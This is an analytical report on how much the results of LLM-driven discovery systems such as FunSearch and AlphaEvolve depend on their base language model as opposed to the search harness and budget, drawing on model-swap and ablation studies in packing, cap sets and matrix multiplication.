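# How far the results of AI discovery systems depend on the language model inside them

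## How a model and a search loop work together, and what it means to inherit general progress

A hybrid discovery system uses a large language model to look for new algorithms, mathematical constructions or engineering designs. The model, a general-purpose program trained on vast amounts of text and code, writes candidate solutions. A separate search procedure tests the candidates, keeps the better ones and gives them back to the model to build on. Google DeepMind built the two best-known examples, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025, and both found mathematical constructions that beat the best previously known. Open-source systems with the same design followed, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve.

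The language model inside such a system is usually one that its developer also offers for programming, office work and conversation. When a better model comes out, the system's owner can swap it in. This report examines how much the results then improve. The more they improve, the more closely progress in these systems follows general progress in language models.

### The loop, with a packing rule as the example

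In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before anyone knows what comes next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. Suppose each bin holds 100 units, the next item measures 30, and two open bins have 38 and 75 units free. Best fit picks the bin with 38 free and leaves a gap of 8, which may be too small for any later item.

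Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch to look for a better rule. They wrote the rule as a short function that gives every open bin a priority score; the item goes into the bin with the highest one. Starting from best fit, the system altered this function in a loop of four steps:

1. The search procedure chooses earlier programs from its store, with a preference for high scorers.
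2. It builds a prompt from them. FunSearch normally used two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, followed by the empty header of a third.
3. The language model writes the missing function.
4. An evaluation program runs the new function on a set of packing problems, counts the bins and returns a score. Functions that crash, run too long or produce an invalid packing drop out, and the rest go into the store.

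The cycle then repeats with a larger store. Several of the resulting rules place an item in the tightest bin only when it would leave almost no gap, and otherwise place it in a bin with more room, so the item above would probably go into the bin with 75 units free. On the largest of four standard test sets, FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit.

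*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics, reduces the same loop to a generator and an evaluator. This leaves out how the store of programs is kept varied. The search stalls if the store fills up with near-copies of one decent program, so designers add methods to prevent this. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes selection methods that balance a program's score against how much it differs from others in traits such as length and complexity. FunSearch kept several separate populations. Every four hours, it wiped the weaker half of the populations and reseeded each from a surviving one.

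The *base model* is the general language model that the system calls to write its programs. In the basic design, its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay frozen during the search. A *proposal* is one candidate that the model writes and the system tests, and the *evaluator* is the program that scores it. The *harness* is everything around the base model: prompts, store, selection rules, tools and evaluator. The *budget* is the amount of search a run may use, measured in proposals, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money or hours. The FunSearch results took on the order of a million proposals, while *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave each run 300.

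The harness also depends on human work, because someone has to state the problem, supply a first program and decide what counts as a good score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. A better result in the second year of a project may therefore be due as much to a better evaluator as to a better model.

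Changing the harness can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a game-playing test, not a discovery loop, but anyone who compares last year's hybrid with this year's could likewise credit the model with a gain that came from the harness.

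To isolate the base model's effect, researchers can do a *model swap*, in which they change the model, keep the harness, task and budget fixed, and compare the final scores. Zhang and colleagues did this with the same starting programs, selection rule and number of proposals for every model. Many published comparisons don't hold all these factors fixed. For example, *CodeEvolve* (2025) takes AlphaEvolve's scores from that system's own paper, but reports runs of OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve under matched configurations and budgets. The matched runs help show the harness's effect, but the comparison with AlphaEvolve mixes the effects of harness, model and budget, so readers can't tell from the scores which made the difference.

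Zhang and colleagues argue that the ability to improve on an earlier program depends on the combination of model, prompt and sampling settings. Even when only the model changes, a prompt tuned for the old model may limit the new one's performance.

### Why it matters where the improvement comes from

A specialist system gets its ability mainly from training for one domain. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, grew stronger because its own team trained it further at Go. AlphaTensor, another DeepMind system, specialised in algorithms for multiplying matrices. Better general language models did not improve either system. A hybrid may improve because a different team, with different aims, released a stronger general model.

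This matters for interpreting milestones. Some researchers want to know how fast AI crosses the human range in a field, from the level of a competent beginner to beyond the best expert. With specialist systems, each field provides a mostly separate observation, because each project had to make its own progress through that range. But if five hybrids set records in packing, scheduling, circuit design, geometry and matrix multiplication within a few months of each other, just after moving to the same new base model, their results would be closer to one observation of the model than to five separate observations. A quick crossing in packing would then be weak evidence about packing itself, because it would mainly reflect the new model.

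The builders expect to inherit progress in this way. Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that it expected the system to keep improving alongside language models, especially as they became better at coding. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had earlier predicted that the rapid development of language models would probably bring FunSearch "samples of far superior quality at a fraction of the cost". Both statements are forecasts, not measurements. The FunSearch forecast also combines two separate benefits to a hybrid, better proposals and cheaper ones. Cheaper proposals help even when they are no better, because the same money pays for more search. A comparison at a fixed number of proposals captures only the gain in quality, whereas one at a fixed cost captures both.

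### Three hypotheses about what sets the pace

The *model hypothesis* is that the base model determines how good a discovery system's results are. If so, switching to a generally stronger model should improve the results at a fixed budget, and a dozen models run in the same harness should rank in much the same order by their results as by their general ability.

Under the *search hypothesis*, results depend mainly on the budget and harness. The model has to meet some minimum standard, such as writing valid code that occasionally contains a good idea, but beyond that its quality matters little. Swapping the model would therefore change the results little, while making ten times as many proposals or using a better selection rule would change them a lot. Testing a swap at several budgets is much more informative than testing it at one, which can mislead. For example, if a strong model needs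 500 proposals to find a good packing rule and a weak one needs 50,000, the choice of model seems to decide everything at a budget of 1,000 proposals but seems not to matter at 100,000.

The *domain-training hypothesis* holds that results depend mainly on whether the model was trained for the field, or even for the single problem. If so, swapping one general model for another should produce small or erratic differences, and a modest model with the right training should beat a generally stronger one without it.

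This last hypothesis is hard to separate from the model hypothesis, because general models have also had much domain training. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found faster progress on three of four measures of capability with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But it warned that those three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, fields that the laboratories have deliberately targeted and in which a machine can check the answers. Hybrid systems also work in fields where a machine can check the answers, because the loop needs an evaluator. So when a new general model improves a packing search, the reason may be that its developers trained it on many similar problems. Swapping only the model cannot show whether such an improvement reflects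 general progress or domain training.

Different hypotheses could also hold for different problems. The model could matter most on a problem that needs an unusual idea, and the budget could matter most on one that needs patient tuning.

### A weak claim and a strong one

"The system improves with its model" can mean two things. The *weak claim* is that a better model gives a better result, which one careful model swap on one task can support. The *strong claim* is that results rise in step with general capability over successive models, so we could predict roughly how fast the hybrid will improve from the rate of progress in language models. Supporting the strong claim requires testing several generations of models in the same harness.

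The weak claim can easily be true without the strong one, because replacing a poor model with a decent one may help a great deal while later upgrades add nothing. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. On simulated packing problems with 100,000 items, the rule that Romera-Paredes and colleagues report was already within 0.03% of the theoretical minimum, so no later model could improve on it by much. The argument about milestones needs the strong claim, or something close to it. If hybrids gain once from a better model and then level off, later general progress can't be used to predict theirs.

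### A yardstick for general progress

Testing the strong claim requires a numerical measure of general capability, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a reasonable choice. It combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41, while the edition charted by Globaia, a site that displays Epoch's data, has more than fifty. A single benchmark would not work, because a test hard enough for the models of 2026 gives nearly every model of 2023 a score close to zero.

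The index gets round this by using models that have taken several of the tests to work out how hard each test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI pins it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150, so only differences between models carry meaning.

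Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier fit starting in April 2024 gave about 15 points a year. In the September 2026 data, the record rises from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Globaia shows a later record of 174, above Epoch's fitted line, which reaches only 170 at the start of 2027. But Globaia also lists GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, so the scale changed between editions, and this may explain part of the jump.

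A rise of fourteen ECI points a year produces different gains on different tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slope. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model needs about 13 more points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, which takes roughly a year at the present pace. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same increase takes about 35 points, or two and a half years. A hybrid's results could likewise rise steadily but slowly as its base model improves. The strong claim requires that a higher ECI consistently goes with better results, but not that the results improve at any particular rate.

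The index is also an imprecise guide to which models to compare. Epoch AI points out that highly specialised models can get a low ECI and still be very capable in their own domain. It publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering, which are probably closer to what a discovery loop needs. The scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 that runs from 159 to 166. Two base models three points apart may not differ in general capability, so a lack of improvement after swapping one for the other is very weak evidence against inheritance.

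## FunSearch: why a larger model brought no gain

In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose FunSearch's language model for speed. They used Codey, a commercial version of Google's PaLM 2 that Google had trained further on a large body of code. A slower model would have written better functions, but fewer of them in the same time, and they preferred quantity. They did not train Codey further on their own problems. They reported that their results were "not too sensitive to the exact choice of LLM" (large language model), as long as the model had been trained on enough code.

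Two years later, Google DeepMind made a stronger claim in a table comparing FunSearch with its successor, AlphaEvolve. The entry for FunSearch reads "small LLMs used; no benefit from larger". If that is right, FunSearch is evidence against the model hypothesis. But the table gives no data for this entry, so support for it has to come from the 2023 experiments and later work with the same design.

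### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid, and three different points lie on a line exactly when their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. In the two-dimensional grid, which has nine points, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) lie on a line because their values in each coordinate add up to 3. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) contain no line, and no cap set in two dimensions is larger.

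Each extra dimension triples the number of points, so the grid in eight dimensions has 6,561. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, too many to check one by one. The largest cap set known in eight dimensions before FunSearch had 496 points.

In FunSearch, the model wrote only a short function that gave each point in the grid a priority, starting from a version that gave every point zero. A fixed program, written by people, then went through the points in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a line. A poor function did little harm, because any function that ran produced a valid cap set of some size. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, think FunSearch is likely to be most useful in settings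 like this, where the model can be imprecise because a rigorous program checks its work. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician, also worked on the original system.

One of the functions produced a cap set of 512 points. The function gave special weight to points whose coordinates match in mirrored positions, such as the second and the last. The team studied the code and worked out an explicit description of the set as four groups of 128 points. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch only equalled the existing records in dimensions three to seven.

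The 512-point set was also a rare find, reached in only 4 of 140 runs (just under 3%). By contrast, all ten runs on one of the bin-packing problems beat the standard rules. Even a second model exactly as good as Codey would have an 86% chance of missing the record in five runs on the cap set problem. It would need about 80 runs for a 90% chance of reaching the record at least once.

### Two code models on one task

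The remark about the choice of model rests on a comparison that used a related problem, the search for admissible sets. An admissible set is a collection of vectors that specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. The target was a symmetric set of 3,003 vectors in 15 dimensions. Finding all 3,003 raises the proven lower bound on the factor by which cap sets grow with each added dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2194.

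Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch five times with Codey and five times with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. Codey found the full set in two runs and StarCoder in none, although StarCoder's sets were still large enough to improve on the earlier bound. The researchers concluded that FunSearch is robust to the choice of model.

The result is compatible with that conclusion but supports it only weakly. If the two models were equally good, Codey would get both successes by chance 22% of the time, so the gap could be luck, or it could be a real advantage that five runs are too few to confirm. The comparison also did not test a small model against a much larger one, and both models had been trained extensively on code. It therefore supports only the narrow claim that one code model could replace another and still produce useful results.

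A third generator in the same experiment used no language model. It altered programs at random by adding, deleting and changing operations from a list the team had written by hand. It did better than the team expected, and they took this as a sign of how much the rest of the system contributes. But it stopped improving at least 240 vectors short of the target, even after generating more than 50 million programs. So the model has to meet some minimum standard, which is consistent with the search hypothesis.

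Changes to the harness had clear effects on this task. The team removed one component at a time and again ran each version five times:

- With only one earlier program in the prompt instead of two, FunSearch found the full set in one run.
- With a single population of programs instead of several, it found large sets but never the full one.
- Without evolution, when the model saw only the initial prompt, it never found the full set and its average result was much worse.
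- Without the fixed program around the priority function, it also never found the full set, and again fell far behind.

The last two versions still used a language model, but they lost most of the benefit of the search. On this evidence, the loop and the human-written framework mattered more than the choice between two code models. The experiment doesn't show how their effect compares with that of model size.

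Speed was attractive partly because of the cost of the work. Finding the full set took about two million programs. The team estimated that repeating such an experiment with StarCoder would take two days on 15 graphics processors and cost $800 to $1,400.

### How a better model can fail to help

A larger model may have brought no gain because the task gave it little to work with. The function was short and the prompt contained almost nothing about the mathematics, whereas AlphaEvolve later gave its models whole files and far more context. Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves believed that the model used little of the problem's context, and described it as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar judgement from Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers. He recalls that the models of the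 time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the field, and he calls the creativity "a product of hill climbing in the code space".

There is another possible explanation, which concerns how varied the proposals are. Consider a toy calculation with invented numbers. The search draws N independent proposals and keeps the best one. Each model's scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Model A has an average score of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Model B has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.7, so its typical proposal is better but its proposals are more alike. The expected best score is

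average + spread × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected largest value among N draws from a bell curve with average 0 and spread 1.

| Proposals (N) | m(N) | Expected best, model A | Expected best, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.86 | 4.40 |

Model B does clearly better with ten proposals, the two are almost equal at a thousand, and model A does better at a million. B's better average gives it a one-point advantage however many proposals are made. A's wider spread gives it an advantage of 0.3 × m(N), which grows with the number of proposals, N. The two advantages are equal at about 1,400 proposals. FunSearch used around a million, so if real models differed in this way, the one with the worse average would have been the better choice.

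A lower price also favors A. If a proposal from A costs a tenth as much as one from B, the price of 1,000 proposals from B covers 10,000 from A. The expected best scores then become 3.85 for A and 3.27 for B.

But a lower price helps less when the budget is large. If both models had a spread of 1, going from 10 proposals to 100 would raise the expected best by 0.97, almost enough to cancel B's better average. Going from one million to ten million would raise it by only 0.44. In this toy example, a wider spread could make up for a worse average at FunSearch's scale, but being ten times cheaper could not do so by itself.

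### What the toy leaves out

The calculation treats every proposal as independent, but FunSearch's proposals build on earlier ones. It therefore describes the version without evolution, which did much worse than the full system. In the full system, a better average could add more than one point, because each improvement becomes the starting point for the next. A narrow spread could also do more harm, because the model may keep rewriting the same program.

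FunSearch's rule for choosing earlier programs makes the second danger serious. Within a population, it groups programs that have identical results and picks group i with probability

P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where s(i) is the group's score, the sum runs over all groups in that population, and T is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. The published starting value of T is 0.1. It falls towards zero over 30,000 programs and then starts again. If the score is the number of points in a cap set, a group that is just one point ahead is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen as the group behind it. Almost every prompt would then contain programs from the leading group. Keeping several populations preserves some variety, but much of the rest has to come from the model.

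The bell curve is also unrealistic at its upper end. It gives model A a small chance of any score, however high, so enough proposals will eventually reach it. A real model may never produce the idea that a problem needs, and then more proposals don't help. The random mutations, for example, were varied and took little compute, but they levelled off well below the target.

Finally, the toy example sets no limit on the score, whereas on some real problems, such as the largest simulated packing problems, scores are already so close to the limit that a better model could gain almost nothing.

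It is unknown whether the variety of the models' proposals explains why larger models didn't help FunSearch, because the comparison between Codey and StarCoder tracked only the best result in each run. The lack of improvement may be explained simply by the function being short and the prompt containing little information.

### Seven models in a rebuilt FunSearch

In early 2025, Ellenberg and colleagues rebuilt FunSearch for mathematicians without access to large computers and used it to run a broader comparison. They tested seven models on three problems, running each model eight times on each problem. Every run had a budget of two million tokens, with input and output tokens weighted by their relative prices.

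Two of the problems gave the clearest contrasts. The first was the cap set problem in eight dimensions. The second comes from research on gaps between prime numbers. For each prime up to 5,000, a program removes a regularly spaced series of whole numbers. The model's function sets where each series starts, and the score is how many numbers remain. The best known score is 672. The table orders the models by cost.

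| Model | Cost per run | Cap set, average | Cap set, best | Primes, average | Primes, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $20 | 388 | 397 | 510 | 563 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $8 | 382 | 396 | 561 | 564 |
| DeepSeek Chat | $3 | 368 | 394 | – | 561 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.88 | 375 | 392 | 541 | 561 |
| Mistral Tiny | $0.80 | 387 | 448 | 558 | 575 |
| Codestral Mamba | $0.50 | 390 | 448 | 510 | 560 |
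| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.50 | 348 | 379 | 503 | 582 |

The dash replaces a published average of 558, which can't be right because eight runs with a lowest score of 421 and a highest of 561 can average at most 544.

Ellenberg and colleagues found little correlation between a model's cost and its performance. GPT-4o cost 40 times as much as Codestral Mamba, but had a slightly lower average on cap sets and the same average on the primes problem. GPT-4o had the highest average on the third problem, which asks for as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The models' averages on that problem ranged from 86.6 to 89.3.

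This is evidence against the model having a strong effect, but price is only a rough guide to general ability, because newer models often cost less than equally capable older ones. With only eight runs, luck could also have affected the results a lot. Some differences between the models look fairly consistent, too. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest average on all three problems, while Mistral Tiny was in or tied for the top three on each. So the choice of model may well matter in FunSearch, even though price doesn't help in choosing one.

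The primes problem also looks a little like the toy calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best average, with all eight scores between 560 and 564. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the worst average, with scores from 434 to 582, but 582 was the highest score any model reached. Haiku would therefore have been the better choice for a single run, and Gemini for the best result out of eight. This example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, because the scores come from whole runs rather than single proposals, and only one run put Gemini ahead.

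None of the seven models came near 512 on cap sets, even though some may have seen the record-breaking program, public since 2023, in training. The small token budget is a likely reason. If a proposal takes about 500 tokens, two million tokens allow about 4,000 proposals, compared with around a million in the original work. The experiment therefore can't show whether a larger model would help at FunSearch's original scale.

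Longer runs did not improve the best scores. The team gave Gemini 2.0 Flash single runs of 100 million tokens, at $25 each, and compared them with its eight short runs, which cost $4 in total. They tried two settings for how often the system replaces its weaker populations. On cap sets, the best long run scored 370 and the best short run 379. On the primes problem the scores were 561 and 582, and on the grid problem both were 90. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that the model relies too heavily on its own earlier choices, which every prompt includes. A single run with fifty times as many tokens therefore gains less than fifty separate runs would, and m(N) in the toy model overstates the gain from a long search.

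In these trials, the framing of the problem affected results more than most changes of model did. On the 64 × 64 grid, Mistral Tiny reached 86 points with the basic set-up. It reached 96 when the team required the pattern of points to be symmetric, matching GPT-4o's best run without that requirement. When the evolved functions instead chose which points to remove from a full grid, a mathematically equivalent task, they did worse on average than random choice.

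### Why better-trained models may vary less

The toy model assumes that a model with a better average has a narrower spread. Post-training may be one reason for this. In this stage, developers teach a model that has learned from raw text to follow instructions and give correct answers. It rewards the kinds of answer that score well, so they become more common, while answers that are usually worse but occasionally brilliant become rarer.

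A result from 2024 fits this account. The paper that introduced PlanSearch, a method in which a model drafts several different plans before writing code, compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The tuned models did better with one attempt at each programming problem, but they lost that lead with many attempts. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct, which is close to keeping the best of N.

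More recently, Weindel and Heckel (2026) used FunSearch's design in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* to look for large sets of binary strings that stay distinguishable after losing some of their digits. As with cap sets, the model wrote a priority function and a fixed program built the set. Weindel and Heckel ran Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, both with and without lengthy reasoning before writing the function. Every run had the same budget of $120.

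Reasoning made the results worse, partly because it used more of the budget for each function. Runs with reasoning therefore tested fewer functions, by a factor of 1.4 to 8.7 depending on the model's size. But even when compared at the same number of functions, runs with reasoning did no better and sometimes did worse. Weindel and Heckel read the reasoning and found that the model often considered unusual ideas, rejected them as too slow or poorly justified, and then settled on a generic rule. The resulting functions averaged 27 lines, compared with 36 without reasoning, and contained fewer branches. Weindel and Heckel found the same disadvantage in another model family, Gemma 4.

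This result shows that extra effort on each proposal can push a model towards cautious, similar answers, which may hurt a search that relies on many attempts that each take little compute. It doesn't directly test post-training, because both modes used the same trained model. The finding might not carry over to problems where a single test takes hours and the search can test only a few hundred proposals.

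Weindel and Heckel also measured how duplicate functions affect the search. They counted two functions as duplicates if both gave every string the same priority, and normally kept only one copy. When they turned this filter off in a search with StarCoder2, a 15-billion-parameter code model, about 66% of the stored functions were duplicates. None of the three runs without the filter matched the best known sizes at every length tested, compared with two of three runs with it.

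In the toy calculation, losing two-thirds of its million proposals would lower model A's expected best by only about 0.2, from 4.86 to 4.65. The larger loss in the real search suggests that duplicates, besides wasting attempts, take up space in the store from which the next prompts come.

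## AlphaEvolve: the 2025 ablation and the later changes of model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, gives its language model far more code to change and far more information than FunSearch did. In the white paper, Google DeepMind claimed that AlphaEvolve "performs increasingly better as the underlying LLM improves". If that is right, the new harness allows the system to benefit from better models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

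### What changed from FunSearch

The two systems differ in almost every part of the loop, according to Google DeepMind's own comparison:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model can change | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to test one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
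| Proposals needed | millions | thousands |
| Content of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, background material and feedback |
| Scores to improve | one | one or several |

A user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change. The base model then proposes a set of edits, each giving a passage of existing code and its replacement, so one proposal can change several distant parts of a long file. The prompt can include equations, the user's instructions and whole research papers, as well as earlier programs with their scores. In a method called meta-prompt evolution, AlphaEvolve also has a language model write instructions for future prompts, which it stores separately and evolves in the same way as the programs.

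In 2025, AlphaEvolve used two base models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, generated most of the suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, the more capable one, occasionally provided better ones. FunSearch's developers had chosen speed over quality, whereas AlphaEvolve's tried to get some of both.

The number of proposals fell from millions to thousands partly because some of the work had moved from the model into the programs it wrote, so the fall doesn't measure only how much the models had improved. A FunSearch program for cap sets built a single set, whereas in AlphaEvolve's usual approach to mathematics, each program is itself a search. It starts from the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains that one slow call to the model can therefore start a computation that quickly tries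 millions of constructions. A thousand such programs would use about eleven and a half days of processor time, so AlphaEvolve's fewer calls to the model don't necessarily mean that it searched less.

Because the models, prompts, programs and tests all changed together, the step from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve can't show how much the better models contributed.

### The first results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 arrangement of smaller blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

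The small saving of one multiplication recurs at every level when a program splits a very large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, then splits each block the same way, and so on. Using 48 multiplications per level instead of 49 reduces the growth of the work for an n × n matrix from roughly n^2.807 to n^2.792. Other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they could not be applied level by level. Google DeepMind says that finding one that could, for matrices of ordinary numbers, had been an open problem for 56 years.

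AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method by improving a standard program rather than writing the method directly. The program gradually adjusts a table of numbers until the table describes a correct way to multiply. The base models rewrote how the program chose its starting values, took each step and measured error. They added random noise to help it escape dead ends, and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values so that rounding at the end would give an exact method. Producing the final program took 15 successive changes.

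AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program, so not all of the gain came from the models.

These results count against a strong form of the domain-training hypothesis, that only a system trained for matrix multiplication could set records in it. AlphaTensor, which was trained for that problem, improved on Strassen's algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices only in binary arithmetic, where every number is 0 or 1. AlphaEvolve, which uses general models, overtook it in other arithmetic. But Google DeepMind did not match the two systems' computing budgets, and the Gemini models had plenty of practice at writing numerical code. The results don't rule out a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which training on programming accounts for most of the success.

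Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One improvement raised the lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping.

Google DeepMind thinks that many of the constructions AlphaEvolve matched but did not beat are probably already optimal. No later model could beat an optimal construction, so the share of records broken is a poor measure for testing the strong claim that results rise in step with general capability.

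### The ablation behind the claim

The evidence for the white paper's claim about models comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system at a time to see how much worse the results become. On matrix multiplication, Google DeepMind tested five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve:

- without evolution, so that the model saw the same initial program every time
- without background information in the prompt
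- without meta-prompt evolution
- with only one part of the program, its measure of error, open to change
- with a single small model in place of the mix of small and large ones

All five ablated versions of AlphaEvolve did worse than the full system, and Google DeepMind calls each component's contribution significant. The team ran every version three times and plotted the average over a set of matrix sizes.

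The fifth removal supports only the weak claim that a better model gives better results, at least on this task. To support the word "increasingly", the experiment would have to show that each better model brings a further gain, but it compares only the small model and the mix. Those two points fit a straight rise, a rise that flattens out and a single jump equally well.

The experiment also changed both the strength of the models and their variety. The paper says AlphaEvolve mixes small and large models "in order to obtain highly diverse samples", and tests the small model alone to see how important the mix is. The full system could therefore have done better because Pro's suggestions were better, or because two different models proposed a wider range of ideas. The ablation did not include a run with Pro alone or with two different small models, either of which would have helped to separate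 these explanations.

Three runs with each is also a small sample. If the mix and the small model were equally good, all three runs with the mix would still beat all three runs with the small model one time in twenty, by luck. Averaging over several matrix sizes makes each run more informative, but it doesn't change that figure, because luck in one run can affect every size.

The ablation plots each version's progress against the fraction of a compute budget used, but it is unclear whether that budget includes the price of the model. If not, the result doesn't show whether the larger model was worth the money.

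The other four removals are evidence for the search hypothesis. Removing evolution, background information or access to the full program did not change the model's capability, yet each removal made the results worse. So both the harness and the model clearly affect results on this task. The two effects may also depend on each other. A strong model can use a long file and a research paper in the prompt, but these might only worsen a weak model's output. Testing this would require running each model in both the full and the reduced harness, but the ablation removed only one component at a time.

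For the kissing-number problem, the team tested only the removal of evolution and of the background information. Removing either one made the results worse, as it had for matrix multiplication. The evidence comparing AlphaEvolve with a small-model version therefore comes only from matrix multiplication.

### Cheap and expensive models on two kinds of problem

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (November 2025), includes a more informative comparison. They used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and also compared a strong model with a much smaller one. They did not name the models, but the strong one cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token.

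The main test was an autocorrelation inequality, which can be stated as a problem about probability. When two numbers are drawn independently from a probability distribution on an interval of length one half and added, some sums are more likely than others. The goal is to choose the distribution that makes the distribution of the sum as flat as possible, measured by the height of its highest peak. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. The best distribution known before AlphaEvolve gave 1.50992, and mathematicians had proved that the peak can't go below 1.28.

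The team ran 50 experiments with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one. The expensive model's proposals tended to be better, and the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to make the same progress. But the least expensive way to beat the known bound was to use the cheap model in many separate runs, at a total model cost of a few dollars.

This model swap had a decent number of runs, and the gap in quality is real. But the gap is modest for a 15- to 30-fold difference in price, and more search made up for it. The search hypothesis predicts this once a model is good enough.

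The result depends on the cost of testing each program, however. Georgiev and colleagues point out that processor time rises in proportion to the number of calls, because every proposal needs a test. So a model that needs twice as many calls also needs twice as many tests. Let c be the price of one call to the cheap model and e the cost of one test. If the expensive model costs p times as much per call and the cheap one needs r times as many calls, then the cheap model is the less expensive choice only when

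r(c + e) < pc + e, that is, when e < c(p − r)/(r − 1)

With r = 2 and p between 15 and 30, the cheap model costs less overall as long as a test costs less than 13 to 28 times as much as one of its calls. If a call costs a tenth of a cent, the limit is between 1.3 and 2.8 cents. A quick mathematical check may well cost less than that, but a test that takes hours on specialised chips costs more. The limit falls as the ratio of calls rises, and Georgiev and colleagues report that this ratio tends to be larger on more difficult problems. If the cheap model needed five times as many calls, it would cost less overall only when a test cost less than 2.5 to 6.25 times as much as a call.

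Which of two models is the better choice therefore depends partly on how long the tests take. FunSearch's tests were short, which helped cheap models. Many of AlphaEvolve's engineering tasks have slow tests, so a better model can be worth its extra cost even when it improves each proposal only a little.

The formula assumes that the cheap model eventually succeeds, but on the Nikodym set problem it did not reach the most elaborate constructions. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid whose lines wrap around at the edges, as in the cap set problem. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that a stronger model matters more on problems that need deeper mathematical insight. They give no run counts for this case, so it is weaker evidence than the autocorrelation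 test, but it is consistent with the view that more proposals cannot make up for a missing idea.

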